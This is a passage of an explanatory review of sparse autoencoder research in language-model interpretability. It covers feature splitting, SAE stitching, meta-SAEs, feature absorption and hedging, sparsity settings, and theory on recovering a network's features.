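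Latents in public dictionaries can also have similar directions but different strongest tokens. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compares pairs of Gemma Scope SAEs and keeps the latents whose directions match with a similarity above 0.7. The median similarity of these matches was 0.90 in one comparison and 0.87 in another, but the two latents had the same strongest token in only 42.7% and 38.8% of matches, respectively. People usually name a latent after looking at its strongest examples, so they could easily give different names to two latents with nearly the same direction.

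### What are the narrow latents?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the finest latents are the real features. On their account, an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, many of them in tight groups that point in similar directions because they have similar effects on the network's output. A small dictionary has to cover each group with one latent, so it would summarise the network's features, and the exact choice of m would matter less than it seems.

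A puzzle about the smallest dictionary supports this account. Many of its latents each responded to every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. It was unclear why the network would use this layer for such a simple rule, which it could have learned elsewhere. Larger dictionaries instead had many "P" latents, each for a different context and with different effects on the output. The single "P" latent seems to have been a blend of these that the network didn't use.

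A larger dictionary may split up a broad concept that the network uses as a whole. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" latent that splits into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, which may leave no latent for punctuation in general. Sometimes the general latent remains but stops activating on cases that a narrower latent now covers, which researchers call absorption.

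Splitting alone doesn't show whether a network represents broad features or narrow ones. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting hierarchies, because it is based on the assumption that every activation is a sum of a few parts. The method would divide "punctuation" into its kinds whether or not the network also represents the category.

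A narrow latent might also be a compound of several features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one for the blue square, but the nine would contain no more information than the six.

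Training still favours the nine compound latents. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, and a blue square contains one unit of each. Separate latents reconstruct the activation with a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions does so with √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so any penalty on total activity favours the compound. A hard cap on s in an SAE has a similar effect, because each compound frees a place for another latent.

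If this happens, m could keep growing long after the SAE has found every feature. Ten properties with ten possible values each need only 100 latents, one per value, but allow 10 billion combinations. The SAE would presumably learn the common combinations first, because a latent for a combination lowers the loss only on inputs where all its parts occur together.

Some features may span several dimensions rather than a single direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) considers this case. If the SAE can activate fewer latents than the feature has dimensions but must keep reconstruction error low, it has to cover the space with many latents that point in slightly different directions. A stricter error target requires more latents for the same feature.

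The days of the week may be an example of this. In the discussion below *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, the online post that led to the work by Leask and colleagues, Bussmann and Leask reported that a single weekday latent in an SAE with 768 latents had become separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in an SAE with 49,152. The old latent pointed roughly in the average direction of the new ones. The larger SAE also had latents that covered several days at once, so the weekday latent did not simply split into one latent for each day.

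A reader suggested checking how often the narrow latents in such cases are active together. If they rarely are, they are probably variants of one concept. If activations usually contain a mixture of them, they are more likely to be axes of a shared space. This test would not identify compounds, because "blue square" and "red square" also never occur together in the example. Detecting a compound requires looking for its parts elsewhere in the dictionary.

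### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues developed a way to separate the latents that add information from those that repeat it. An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its active latents, so a researcher can add a latent from one SAE to another trained on the same layer without any conversion. Their method, SAE stitching, works as follows:

1. Take a latent from the larger SAE and find the most similar direction in the smaller SAE.
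2. Add the latent to the smaller SAE, keeping its original encoder and decoder weights, and measure the change in reconstruction error.
3. If the error falls, the latent has supplied something that was missing. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the sum now contains it twice.
4. Since testing every combination of latents would take too long, use the similarity from step 1 as a shortcut. Call the latent novel if the similarity is below a threshold, and a reconstruction latent if it is above.
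5. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE.
6. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller SAE that it resembles. Replace each connected group of old latents with the new ones linked to it.

Leask and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2. In the earlier post, Bussmann and Leask call this somewhat arbitrary, but it was near the point where latents went from mostly reducing the error to mostly increasing it. They give these counts for the 1,536 latents of the second-smallest SAE, added one at a time to the smallest.

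| Highest similarity to the smaller SAE | Error fell | Error rose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less (novel) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 | 879 |

By this threshold, 43% of the latents were novel, although the post's own summary gives 35%. One novel latent was active on the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller SAE was a latent for words such as "suggest" and "note", with a similarity of only 0.35. The smaller SAE was also noticeably worse at rebuilding activations on tokens where the "make sure" latent was active. By contrast, both SAEs had a latent for the word "with", and these two latents had a similarity of 0.99.

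The threshold predicts the effect on the error well for novel latents but much less well for reconstruction latents, nearly a third of which reduced the error when added. If latents were classified by whether they reduced the error instead of by the threshold, 59% would count as novel. But a latent can reduce the error without adding new information. A penalty on total activity makes an SAE underestimate how strongly each latent should be active, so a near-copy of an existing latent may help by making up the shortfall.

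A low similarity doesn't prove novelty either. A compound of two equal, perpendicular parts has a similarity of 0.71 to each, just above the threshold, but a compound of three such parts has a similarity of only 0.58 to each and would count as novel. But adding such a compound to a dictionary that already had all three parts should usually raise the error, and only 29 of the 657 novel latents raised it. Most of the 657 therefore probably supplied information that the smallest SAE lacked.

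Together, the 657 novel latents reduced the smallest SAE's error by almost 10%, while a 1,536-latent SAE trained from scratch had 18% less error than the smallest SAE. Swapping the connected groups generally raised the error a little but almost always lowered s, so these latents mainly gave a sparser description of what the smaller SAE could already describe.

Some groups had one old latent and several new ones, as ordinary splitting would produce. In other groups, one new latent resembled several old ones. Leask and colleagues interpret these new latents as possible compounds, which fits Bricken and colleagues' observation that latents can merge as the dictionary grows.

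They also applied the method to two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. There, the effect switched from reducing the error to increasing it at a similarity of about 0.4, so they used that as the threshold. Chance doesn't explain either value, since two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04. But the proportion of novel latents depends on a cutoff that researchers have to set again for each network, so a figure such as 43% doesn't apply to SAEs in general.

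Bussmann and Leask also built "Frankenstein SAEs" by starting with the smallest SAE and repeatedly adding the novel latents from larger ones. After they retrained the decoder, a version with 40,214 latents had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. As they acknowledge, part of the improvement came from looser sparsity, because the hybrids used many more latents at once. One with 10,485 latents had an s of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar width. The lower error therefore doesn't by itself show that more than half of the large dictionary was redundant.

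### Breaking latents into parts

Stitching can identify a possible compound but can't break it down. To do that, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first SAE's latents instead of on activations. The entries in the meta-SAE's dictionary, called meta-latents, are directions that many of the original latents share.

A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents was trained on the 49,152 latents of the GPT-2 SAE, with each latent serving as one training example. An average of four meta-latents could be active per latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents that included "scientist", "Germany", "famous person", astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Those for the rugby latent included sports, Ireland and words starting with R, and those for the Android operating system latent included mobile phones, operating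 systems and cities in California.

These meta-latents accounted for 55% of the variance in the original directions. By a rough calculation, the best four out of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 6% of a random vector with 768 dimensions. Training could improve on that, but the original directions clearly share a lot of structure. Whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may well be in the 45% of the variance that remains unexplained.

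To check whether the decompositions made sense, Leask and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, describe each latent and meta-latent. They then gave it the descriptions of the meta-latents that made up one latent and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 random latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so recognising a broad subject such as sport would often have been enough. A harder test would have used related latents as the wrong options, such as other physicists when the correct answer was Einstein.

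The meta-latents also resembled the latents of the ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, which is similar in size to the meta-SAE. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from ordinary SAEs and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction became only slightly worse. This supports their view that many latents in large dictionaries combine concepts that smaller dictionaries represent separately.

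### Does this rule out canonical units?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken down further). They conclude that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce such a set. Stitching shows that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, and the meta-SAE suggests that a larger one was not atomic. If widening a dictionary makes it more complete but less atomic, there may be no width at which it is both.

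Leask and colleagues give strong evidence that the dictionaries they tested are incomplete, which matches the missing earthquake latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. A wider dictionary could still be complete. They acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no SAE as large as those of Templeton and colleagues.

The claim that latents are not atomic depends on treating a shared direction as a shared part. Einstein's direction may overlap with those for "scientist" and "Germany" because the network builds Einstein out of these features. It may also overlap because the network has a separate Einstein feature that makes similar words more likely to those the other two features promote. Bricken and colleagues explain the similar directions of related features in this second way. A meta-SAE could find common directions in either case. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to test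 whether later layers respond to Einstein as a unit or only to the parts.

The claim also depends on how the SAE was trained. In the example of colours and shapes, compounds appear because they lower the sparsity penalty, not because of anything in the network. If compounds appear in GPT-2 mainly for the same reason, the result is a limitation of this kind of training, and a method that didn't favour compounds might still recover "blue" and "square" at any width. Dictionaries of single directions would also not be canonical if the network's units were multidimensional spaces, as they may be for weekdays.

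When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so retraining alone explains few of the 43% that were novel at twice the width. But they trained these SAEs with a penalty on total activity, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, notes that stability between training runs may depend on the type of SAE. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes individual latents as unstable between runs, although the spaces they span recur. Other comparisons from 2026 suggest that many latents persist across widths.

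Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several dictionary widths and choosing the one that suits the task, and their tests illustrate why. When they used the single best latent to predict a known property of text, such as its language or the sentiment of a review, the effect of width on accuracy varied across the eight datasets. In another test, they removed the latents most relevant to one concept and measured how much this damaged a classifier for that concept while sparing classifiers for others. Wider dictionaries generally did worse, though not with every increase in width.

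## Why do general concepts develop gaps or blend together?

Splitting is fairly easy to notice because the broad latent disappears. Absorption and feature hedging leave it in place but change what it represents. In absorption, narrower latents activate instead of it on some of the inputs it should cover. In feature hedging, the dictionary is too small to represent the broad feature and another one separately, so part of the other gets mixed into the latent's direction. Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows and hedging gets worse as it shrinks, so there may be no size that avoids both.

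### The "starts with S" latent that skips "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 seemed to represent words starting with S and detected them with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". Latent 1085 activated on "short" and variants such as "SHORT".

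The network could still identify the first letter of "short". Chanin and colleagues gave it a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then asked for the first letter of "short". They set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how far the score for "S" fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect, but the effect almost vanished when they removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent before zeroing it. Latent 1085, which appeared to represent a single word, was therefore also supplying that word's first letter.

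Latent 1085 does this even though its similarity to the "starts with S" direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. It activates about five times as strongly as latent 6510, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

People would name latent 6510 from the inputs where it is most active, and this gap isn't visible in those inputs. That could matter a great deal if someone relied on a latent to detect every case of bias or deception, which is one of the uses Chanin and colleagues have in mind.

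### Why training rewards the gap

The parent concept here is "starts with S" and the child is "short". Suppose their directions, p and c, are perpendicular and have length one, and that both are present at strength 1 in the word "short", so its activation is p + c. As with the blue square, two separate latents reconstruct this activation with a total activity of 2. A single child latent pointing along p + c reconstructs it with an activity of √2, or about 1.41, so the parent latent can stay off.

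Blue things and squares also occur separately, so a dictionary with a latent for blue squares still needs latents for "blue" and "square". But "short" never occurs without "starts with S", so the combined latent can replace the latent for "short". The dictionary has two latents with or without absorption, so absorption can happen even when an SAE has no spare latents.

The gap can also open gradually. Suppose the child latent takes over a share δ of the parent's direction. On the word "short", the parent latent then needs an activity of only 1 − δ, while the child latent needs √(1 + δ²):

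total activity = 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

The total falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1, while the reconstruction stays exact. Training can therefore move from two correct latents to full absorption without making the total or the reconstruction worse at any point. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a version in which the child latent's direction can grow longer than one, so the total falls from 2 to 1.

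The encoder creates the gap by subtracting some of the child's direction from the parent's. The parent latent's encoder direction is p − δc, which gives 1 for other words starting with S and 1 − δ for "short". Its decoder direction is still exactly p, so someone who compared only decoder directions would conclude that the SAE had learned the parent perfectly.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training an SAE with four latents on four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, it learned an absorbed pair and still recovered the other two. The number of latents matched the number of features in both cases, so setting m equal to M does not guarantee the right concepts.

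Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied from input to input, its latent still activated at 0.22 when the child was also present, compared with 1 when the parent was alone. If the parent was somewhat weaker than usual, the latent switched off. Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy isn't strict. In another test, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent latent's activity still fell to 0.67 when both were present.

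### Measuring absorption with first letters

In a real network, there is usually no way to know where a latent should have activated, but a latent for a word's first letter can be checked against the spelling. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing. They then searched every Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 or 65,536 latents on the model's residual stream for latents that could also detect first letters. They also trained their own SAEs on two smaller language models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

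They measured absorption as follows:

1. Find the latents that represent a letter. Start with the best one, and add another only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents activate.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much the network's score for the correct letter would fall if each active latent were zero.
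4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and its direction has a similarity above 0.025 with the probe's.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classified correctly.

Step 1 prevents the measure from counting ordinary splitting as absorption. For example, one SAE had separate latents for lower-case and upper-case L that together covered the letter well. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds in step 4 by inspecting the data by hand, but they say that a wide range of values would work. For "short", the largest effect was above 6 and all the others were well below 0.5.

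Every SAE tested showed absorption. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. It varied a lot between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. The evidence on width comes from only two sizes, so it does not show how the rate would change in an SAE with millions of latents.

The measure probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases in which several latents absorb the letter together or the parent latent activates weakly instead of switching off. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the network has moved the first-letter information to the end of the prompt, so changing the activation at the word itself has little effect.

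No SAE had latents that detected first letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with few active latents, the letter latents tended to be right when they activated but missed many words. In SAEs with many active latents, they tended to miss fewer words but were wrong more often. The best average scores came with s between 25 and 50 in the first half of the network and between 50 and 100 in the second half. The best value differed by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest s.

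Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the network's answers by switching off the latent for a word's real first letter and switching on the latent for another letter. The answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would explain at least some of the failures, since switching off the "starts with S" latent can't affect a word if the latent was already off for that word. The edits worked better with the narrower SAEs, which also had less absorption.

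First letters may be unusually prone to absorption, because a word's identity determines its first letter and SAEs often have latents for individual words. The toy experiments suggest that looser hierarchies would produce weaker gaps. But the first-letter experiment shows that counting latents can be misleading even when each one has a plausible name. The network uses a single direction for "starts with S", but describing it fully with latents would require latent 6510, latent 1085 and every other latent that has absorbed the letter.

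### Why latents avoid overlapping

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, by William Dorrell, generalises the argument to parents and children at any angle. Dorrell looked for conditions that a dictionary must meet if no small change to it can lower the training loss. For two latents P and C that are sometimes both off, with an angle θ between their directions, one such condition is:

1 − cos θ ≤ (highest activity of C while P is off) / (average activity of C over all inputs)

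If C activates only when P does, the right side is 0, so the condition requires cos θ = 1. A latent that activates only while another is active is therefore unstable unless both point in the same direction.

The left side is the reduction in total activity from a little absorption. If C absorbs a small share δ of P's direction, P's activity can fall by δ while C's rises by only about δ cos θ, so the total falls by δ(1 − cos θ). The right side measures how much the data limit this change. When C is active without P, the SAE would have to subtract the unwanted part of P's direction, but it can't because latents cannot have negative activity.

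Dorrell's full condition covers all the latents together, with each latent's activity shifted to average zero and scaled so that its lowest value is −1. For each latent, the list of cosines of its angles with the others, with signs reversed, must be a weighted average of the others' activity patterns on inputs where that latent is off. A group of latents can fail this test even if every pair in it passes.

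Splitting and absorption both solve the problem by keeping a parent and its children from being active together. If a layer represents both dogs and labradors, splitting replaces the "dog" latent with one for each breed. Absorption keeps the "dog" latent but limits it to dogs whose breed has no latent of its own. In both cases, the labrador latent is active only when the other dog latents are off. If it is active on one input in a hundred, always at the same strength, the right side of the condition is 100. The left side cannot exceed 2, so the pair easily meets the condition.

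Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The 3,700 latents active on more than 0.5% of tokens form about 14 million ordered pairs, and none violated the condition on text like that used for training. To check that violations were possible, Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers and other kinds of text, and found 22 violations at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4. English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code produced some.

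The violations on French text came from latents that normally respond to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On a French page, such a latent is active almost everywhere, including every time a latent for a grammatical feature is active. That makes it a parent of the grammar latent, although the two rarely overlap in English. Whether one latent is another's parent therefore depends on the text as well as the dictionary.

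The clean result on the training text is weaker evidence than 14 million pairs might suggest. The formula uses the highest activity of C while P is off, so a single token on which C is active without P can let a pair pass. The test shows that these latents are not strictly nested, but some could still be nested 99% of the time. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, and it describes an ideal dictionary with the best possible activities for each input, which an SAE's encoder may not achieve.

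As with punctuation, the lack of nested latents is weak evidence about the network itself. For first letters, the tests on "short" provide separate evidence that the network represents both the general feature and the specific one, because they measured how a direction affected the network's answers.

### Dictionaries that are too narrow

Suppose the dictionary has a latent for "dog" but is too small to also have one for "labrador". Dorrell's analysis predicts that the "dog" latent will include part of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies this problem in detail and traces it to the reconstruction error.

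In one of their cases, a parent and a child have perpendicular directions of length one, and the SAE has a single latent and no offset. Out of every ten inputs, three contain only the parent, one contains both and six contain neither. The latent can point exactly along the parent's direction or tilt towards the child. The table compares the squared errors for the parent's direction with those for the best direction.

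| Direction of the latent | Error when the parent is alone | Error when both are present | Total for ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.96 parent + 0.29 child | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The pure parent latent has no error on three inputs but misses the child entirely on the fourth. The tilted latent has a small error on all four, but its total error is 30% lower. Both latents are active on the same four inputs, so limiting the number of active latents would not discourage the tilt. Chanin and colleagues found that a penalty on total activity did not change the best direction either.

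They also trained an SAE on a similar pair, where the child was present on a fifth of the parent's inputs. The SAE's latent contained about a quarter as much of the child's direction as of the parent's, close to the 0.24 that the same calculation gives.

With a second latent, the SAE can represent both features, but the sparsity penalty then causes absorption. Ordinary training therefore fails to produce a correct parent latent at either width, because the parent's direction is wrong with one latent and its activations have a gap with two. Narrowing the dictionary to avoid absorption would bring back hedging. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes at once, reduce absorption but increase hedging.

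Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. In the single-latent experiments, a correlation between two features was enough to cause it, although a strong sparsity penalty could prevent it if the correlation was positive and fairly weak. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the missing feature, and increasing the penalty didn't help. When the features were independent, the latent was correct, but the SAE's constant offset included some of the missing feature. For features that were merely correlated, hedging disappeared once the SAE had a latent for each.

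To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues used the fact that a new latent should draw its feature out of the old latents that had mixed it in. They started with a trained SAE and made two versions, one unchanged and one with 64 extra latents. After training both on the same additional text, they compared the decoder directions of the original latents. Their measure, the hedging degree, is the average of this quantity over all the original latents:

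difference along the 64 new directions − difference along 64 random directions

They compared decoder directions because absorption changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder. In SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below than at larger widths, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested. The number of active latents had little effect by comparison, though hedging was somewhat greater in SAEs with a hard cap when s was very low.

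In one case, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to represent links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. Among the original latents, the one whose component in the new latent's direction shrank the most represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. This more general latent seems to have covered CSS links until the new latent represented them separately.

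The hedging degree shows that existing latents change when the dictionary grows, but it doesn't directly measure how much less useful hedging makes them. It's also unclear how far the trend continues, since Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE was about 500 times as wide as the largest one here. But even that SAE lacked latents for many of London's boroughs. If the network has separate features for them, some of the SAE's latents may well be hedging too.

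### The wrong number of active latents

Choosing the right m isn't enough if s is wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial activations for which they knew the number of features, their directions and how many were active on average. They gave each SAE as many latents as there were features and varied only s. They mostly used a design that fixes the average s across a batch of inputs, so s doesn't have to be a whole number.

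Their smallest example had five features, with two active on average. Feature 0 tended to occur with each of the other four. At s = 2, the SAE recovered all five features. At s = 1.8, the latents for the other four all contained some of feature 0, even though this SAE had started training from the correct answer. When feature 0 instead tended not to occur with the others, their latents contained a negative amount of it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might similarly contain a negative amount of Harry Potter, because the two subjects rarely appear together.

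The cause is much the same as in hedging. Suppose an SAE has latents for "blue" and "square" but can activate only one of them on a blue square. The latent it activates has to represent both features on that input but only one on others, like the single latent in the parent and child example. Tilting that latent towards the missing feature lowers the total error. Unlike in hedging, the SAE has a latent for the missing feature but can't activate it on that input.

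A larger example had 50 features, with 11 active on average. At s = 11, the SAE recovered all 50. At s = 5, every latent was a mixture. At s = 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed several features. Starting too low also did more lasting damage than starting too high. An SAE that started at s = 20 and moved gradually to 11 during training ended with the correct features, whereas one that started at s = 2 still had many incorrect latents.

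The mistake cannot be detected from the reconstruction error. With s = 5, the trained SAE had a lower error (2.73) than the correct dictionary (4.88), which was also limited to five active latents on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, when s is too low, small changes to the correct dictionary can always reduce the error, so training moves away from it. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting their error against s. If s is below the true value, the correct dictionary would look worse on such a plot than one that mixes features.

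They propose looking at the directions instead. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their directions should overlap more. The proposed measure is the average overlap between all pairs of latents, where vᵢ and vⱼ are two latents' decoder directions:

average overlap = 2/(m(m − 1)) × Σ |cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)|

In the example with 50 features, the average overlap was lowest at the true s of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that, for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, the s chosen by their method also gave the best results at detecting known properties of text from a few latents. They conclude that s is too low in most commonly used SAEs. However, the features in the toy examples were all perpendicular, so any overlap had to come from the SAE. In a real layer with superposition, the features themselves overlap, so the s with the least overlap may not be the correct one.

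A low s may also contribute to absorption. In one toy experiment in *A is for Absorption*, an SAE with an average of two active latents per input learned an absorbed pair even without a penalty on total activity. But the frequencies of the twelve features add up to 2.14 per input, so s was slightly too low. Absorption reduces the required average to 1.9, which is within the limit. It is therefore unclear whether such an SAE would still absorb at the correct s. With a penalty on total activity, absorption lowers the loss whatever the value of s.

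The correct number of active latents per input, s, also depends on the dictionary size, m. A dictionary that holds only some of the layer's features should have fewer active latents than one that holds them all, because some of the features active on each input have no latent. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, s barely rose with the width, so if it was about right for the narrowest dictionary, it may have been too low for the widest. Some of the compounds in the wide dictionaries may therefore result from the sparsity setting rather than the width.

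## Do larger dictionaries approach a fixed set of features?

If a layer has a fixed set of features, increasingly wide SAEs should find more of them until none are left. Dorrell's (2026) analysis of ideal dictionaries implies that splitting can continue until nearly every activation in the training data has its own latent. By contrast, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that wider dictionaries recover a growing set of the network's most common features and keep those already found. Both results can hold because they assume different training objectives and data.

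### One latent per ray

Dorrell considers a dictionary with the best possible activities for every input, without an encoder to restrict them. Training minimizes the average of this quantity over all inputs, where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty:

squared error + 2λ × total activity

As with the blue square, this penalty is lower for one latent than for two. The paddling dog's activation was (4, 3). With no offset, a "dog" latent and a "water" latent rebuild it with a total activity of 4 + 3 = 7, while a single latent pointing at it needs 5. The same is true of any activation that uses two latents with different directions, because a straight line is shorter than a route with a corner. So if the dictionary can be any size, the best solution has at most one active latent per activation, pointing at it from the offset.

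Activations can share a latent if they lie on the same ray, meaning in the same direction from the offset but at different distances. A dictionary therefore needs one latent per ray. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross, and only four latents ever activated, one for each arm.

The number of rays depends on where the offset is. When λ is very small, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. For one-dimensional data this is the ordinary median, so two latents are always enough, one for each side. If more than half of the values are at the minimum, the median is also the minimum, and one latent is enough.

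A larger λ also reduces the count, because an activation within a distance λ of the offset gets no latent, since using one would add more penalty than the error it removed. For the four photographs, the geometric median is (3.33, 3.33), and each photograph lies on its own ray from that point, so the best dictionary has four latents when λ is 0.5. When λ is 1, the best offset for the same photographs moves to about (3.29, 3.29), and both photographs of a dog in water are within 0.77 of it. The best dictionary then has two latents, one for the dog on the lawn and one for the empty lake.

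In a layer with thousands of dimensions, two activations will almost never lie on exactly the same ray. So the best number of latents would be close to the number of activations further than λ from the offset, and would depend mainly on how much text the researcher collected.

Current SAEs are probably far from this limit. By Dorrell's test, another latent can lower the loss if any activation has an error longer than λ. For the GPT-2 SAE with 24,576 latents, λ was about 2.3 for a typical token, while the error had a standard deviation of about 3 along its largest directions, so many tokens probably had errors longer than λ. A real SAE may also never reach the limit, because its encoder uses a single weighted sum to determine whether a latent is active, and this may not be enough to separate one activation from all its neighbours.

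### When only one dictionary fits

Peng and colleagues make a stronger assumption about the network. They assume that every activation is a sum of M feature directions, each multiplied by a nonnegative strength, with at most s₀ features active at once. They also assume that no combination of up to 2s₀ directions comes close to cancelling out. The length of the combined vector is always at least γ times the Euclidean norm of its coefficients, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. This ensures that the activation determines the strengths.

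Squires and Ravikumar derive a version of an older theorem for the case in which the researcher already knows the dictionary's size and its sparsity, s. If every set of 2s directions is linearly independent, and every combination of s concepts occurs with freely varying strengths, only one dictionary of that size and sparsity fits the data, apart from the order and scaling of its concepts. They point out that the usual SAE lacks this guarantee because nothing in its design keeps the directions independent, though a researcher can still check for uniqueness after training.

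In practice nobody knows M or s₀, so Peng and colleagues compare dictionaries of different sizes and sparsities. They assume that the features are rich, which means that every set of s₀ features occurs together with freely varying strengths. For example, the strengths can't be limited to a few fixed ratios. Now suppose that another dictionary, with m directions and at most s of them active, also satisfies the condition on cancelling and rebuilds every activation exactly. Their theorem has three parts:

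- s cannot be smaller than s₀.
- If m = M and s = s₀, the dictionary is the network's own, possibly in a different order.
- If m is smaller than M, s must be at least 2s₀.

Under these assumptions, M is a definite number, the size of the smallest dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly while keeping s as low as possible. But real SAEs never rebuild activations exactly, so a researcher could not find M by applying this definition directly.

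For almost every choice of directions, a dictionary that is too small has to pay much more than double. If m is between d and M, some inputs need at least this many active latents:

s ≥ 1 + (d − 1) × (M − m)/M

With d = 4,096, a dictionary with 10% fewer entries than the network has features would need at least 411. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and have published proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

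The uniqueness theorem is compatible with Dorrell's limit, in which a single latent describes each activation, because the theorem concerns all the activations the layer could produce, while the limit concerns only those a researcher has collected. In the example of the four photographs, the features are "dog" and "water", so s₀ = 2, yet a dictionary of four latents reconstructs the activations exactly with s = 1. This is possible because the activations lie on only four lines, so the features are not rich. If the layer could produce every ratio of dog to water, the activations would lie on infinitely many lines, and no finite dictionary could reconstruct them all exactly with s = 1. Any finite set of activations lies on finitely many lines, so its features cannot be rich when s₀ is at least 2.

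The condition on cancelling also excludes Dorrell's widest dictionaries. A dictionary with a latent for every ray would contain many pairs of latents that point in nearly the same direction, and subtracting one latent in such a pair from the other leaves almost nothing.

### The recovery principle

SAEs used in practice probably have fewer latents than the network has features. For these smaller dictionaries, Peng and colleagues prove a result that they call the recovery principle. It adds the following assumptions:

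- Exactly s₀ features are active on every input, with strengths spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1.
- No feature always accompanies another. Whenever one is active, any other has at least some fixed probability of being absent.
- The dictionary allows s₀ active latents, and its squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size.

Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and T(m) the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. The dictionary then recovers every feature for which

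pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

The constant C does not depend on m or M. "Recovers" means that some latent has nearly the same direction as the feature and is active on nearly the same inputs. T(m) falls as m grows, so a larger dictionary recovers every feature that the theorem guarantees for a smaller one, as well as less common ones.

The proof works roughly as follows, here with three active features at a time:

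1. Take all the inputs that contain a dog, grass and sunshine. Their activations fill a three-dimensional space.
2. If the dictionary rebuilds them well, three of its latents must span nearly the same space. The dictionary can't use a different trio for every activation, because the condition on cancelling prevents the best activities from changing abruptly between similar activations.
3. Do the same for inputs that contain a dog, water and a boat, which gives another trio of latents.
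4. The two spaces have only the dog's direction in common. The trios therefore share one latent, which must point in nearly that direction.
5. A dictionary with a low total error must rebuild most combinations of common features well, so it recovers those features.

How many features this guarantees depends on how quickly their frequencies fall. If pᵢ is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, then T(m) is roughly proportional to m^(1−α). The condition then holds for about the first m^(1−1/α) features, multiplied by an unknown constant that the table leaves out.

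| α | m = 4,096 | m = 131,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 51 |
| 2 | 64 | 362 |
| 3 | 256 | 2,580 |

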